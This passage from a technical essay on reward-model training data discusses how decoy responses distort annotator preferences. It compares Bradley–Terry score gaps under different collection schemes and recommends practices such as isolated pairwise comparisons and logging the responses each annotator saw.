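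Here C(X, d) contains the options the person is willing to choose from set X under conditions d, such as the order of presentation. The rule covers only situations the analyst considers relevant to welfare.

Suppose an annotator makes the following choices.

| Choice set | Choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | B |
| A and D | A |
| B and D | D |
| A, B and D | A |

The decoy reverses the choice between A and B. Each is chosen at least once when the other is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, P*, leaves them unranked, even though it ranks A above D and D above B. Bernheim and Rangel use the same pattern to show that P* need not be transitive. They also prove that P* never contains a cycle, and that no other criterion can make finer distinctions without overruling some of the person's choices.

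A reward model with fixed scores can't represent this result, because if A scores above D and D scores above B, A must also score above B.

Leaving the disputed comparison out of the training data can distort the rewards further. In the earlier decoy example, annotators who see pairs are evenly divided between A and B, but A beats D more often than B does. If developers drop the comparisons between A and B, the other two comparisons give A a lead of 2.03, compared with 0.51 when Plackett–Luce is fitted to first choices with the decoy. Developers who want the reward model to treat A and B as equals have to add that information, for example as a tie.

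The word "never" is also too strict for noisy annotators, since nearly every response wins occasionally. A practical version could rank A above B only if a clear majority prefers A in every kind of set tested. Developers could also report a range for the score gap. In the decoy example, the gap would range from 0 in the pair to 0.51 with D present, so neither response would have a lead that holds in both sets.

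Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude a choice if outside evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American pedestrians in Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road. An annotator who overlooked a response or missed a factual error would be similar. But an annotator who correctly notices that A is better than D hasn't misunderstood anything, so this rule gives no reason to discard either the choice from the pair or the choice from the set of three. Asking the annotator which of the two choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict, because their answer is another choice made under particular conditions.

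They also prove that when inconsistencies are small, ignoring them gives nearly the right ranking. This result is less reassuring for reward models, because training magnifies even small errors in the gaps between scores.

### What developers can do when they collect data

Developers can take some precautions without knowing which explanation is correct. The table shows several of them applied to the same decoy example, assuming that each pair is compared equally often and that the reward model can distinguish all the responses.

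| Data used to fit Bradley–Terry | A's score lead over B |
|---|---|
| Rankings of A, B and D, split into pairs | 0.67 |
| Isolated pairs | 0.33 |
| Isolated pairs, without A against B | 2.03 |
| Rankings, half with D and half with an equally strong decoy for B | 0 |
| Only A and B, with D removed before annotation | 0 |

Showing annotators each pair in isolation keeps D from affecting how they compare A with B. A still leads B by 0.33 because A beats D more often than B does. Collecting more direct comparisons of A and B would shrink this lead. Developers should also avoid giving one annotator several pairs from the same prompt, since the annotator may remember an earlier response.

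Comparing responses in isolated pairs takes more work, since four responses require six comparisons instead of one ranking. It also can't reveal some of the differences between annotators that larger sets can. Judging each response alone avoids comparisons altogether, but it lowered accuracy in the Jev experiment.

Removing near-duplicate responses prevents vote splitting only if developers do it before annotators choose. Once two copies have split the vote, neither deleting one copy nor clone-robust weighting gives its votes to the other. Early removal also removes some decoys, because a slightly damaged copy looks much like the original. But a strict filter could discard a pair that differs only in one crucial fact, even though the reward model may need that comparison.

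Random sampling doesn't balance decoys if all the responses come from a language model that favors one style, because most of the decoys will be in that style too. Developers could instead assign each pair of responses, A and B, at random to appear alone, with a weaker version of A or with a weaker version of B. The two kinds of decoy would then be equally common, and comparing the three conditions would show how strong each decoy's effect was. The errors would cancel fully only if the two effects were equally strong, which may not be the case, since Heath and Chatterjee found violations of regularity only when decoys favored the higher-quality brand.

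If users will choose from several suggestions, developers may want to predict the context effects in that set. They can use a set-dependent model for the prediction and train on comparisons without decoys, to avoid rewarding the language model for producing decoys.

All of these options depend on knowing what annotators saw. For each judgment, developers can store every response shown, the order of the responses, a pseudonymous annotator identifier and any earlier judgments on the same prompt. Storing this information doesn't correct the effects by itself, but developers can't reliably reconstruct it later. The PRISM dataset includes the sets of responses that participants rated together, so Bakshi and colleagues could use it two years later to test IIA.
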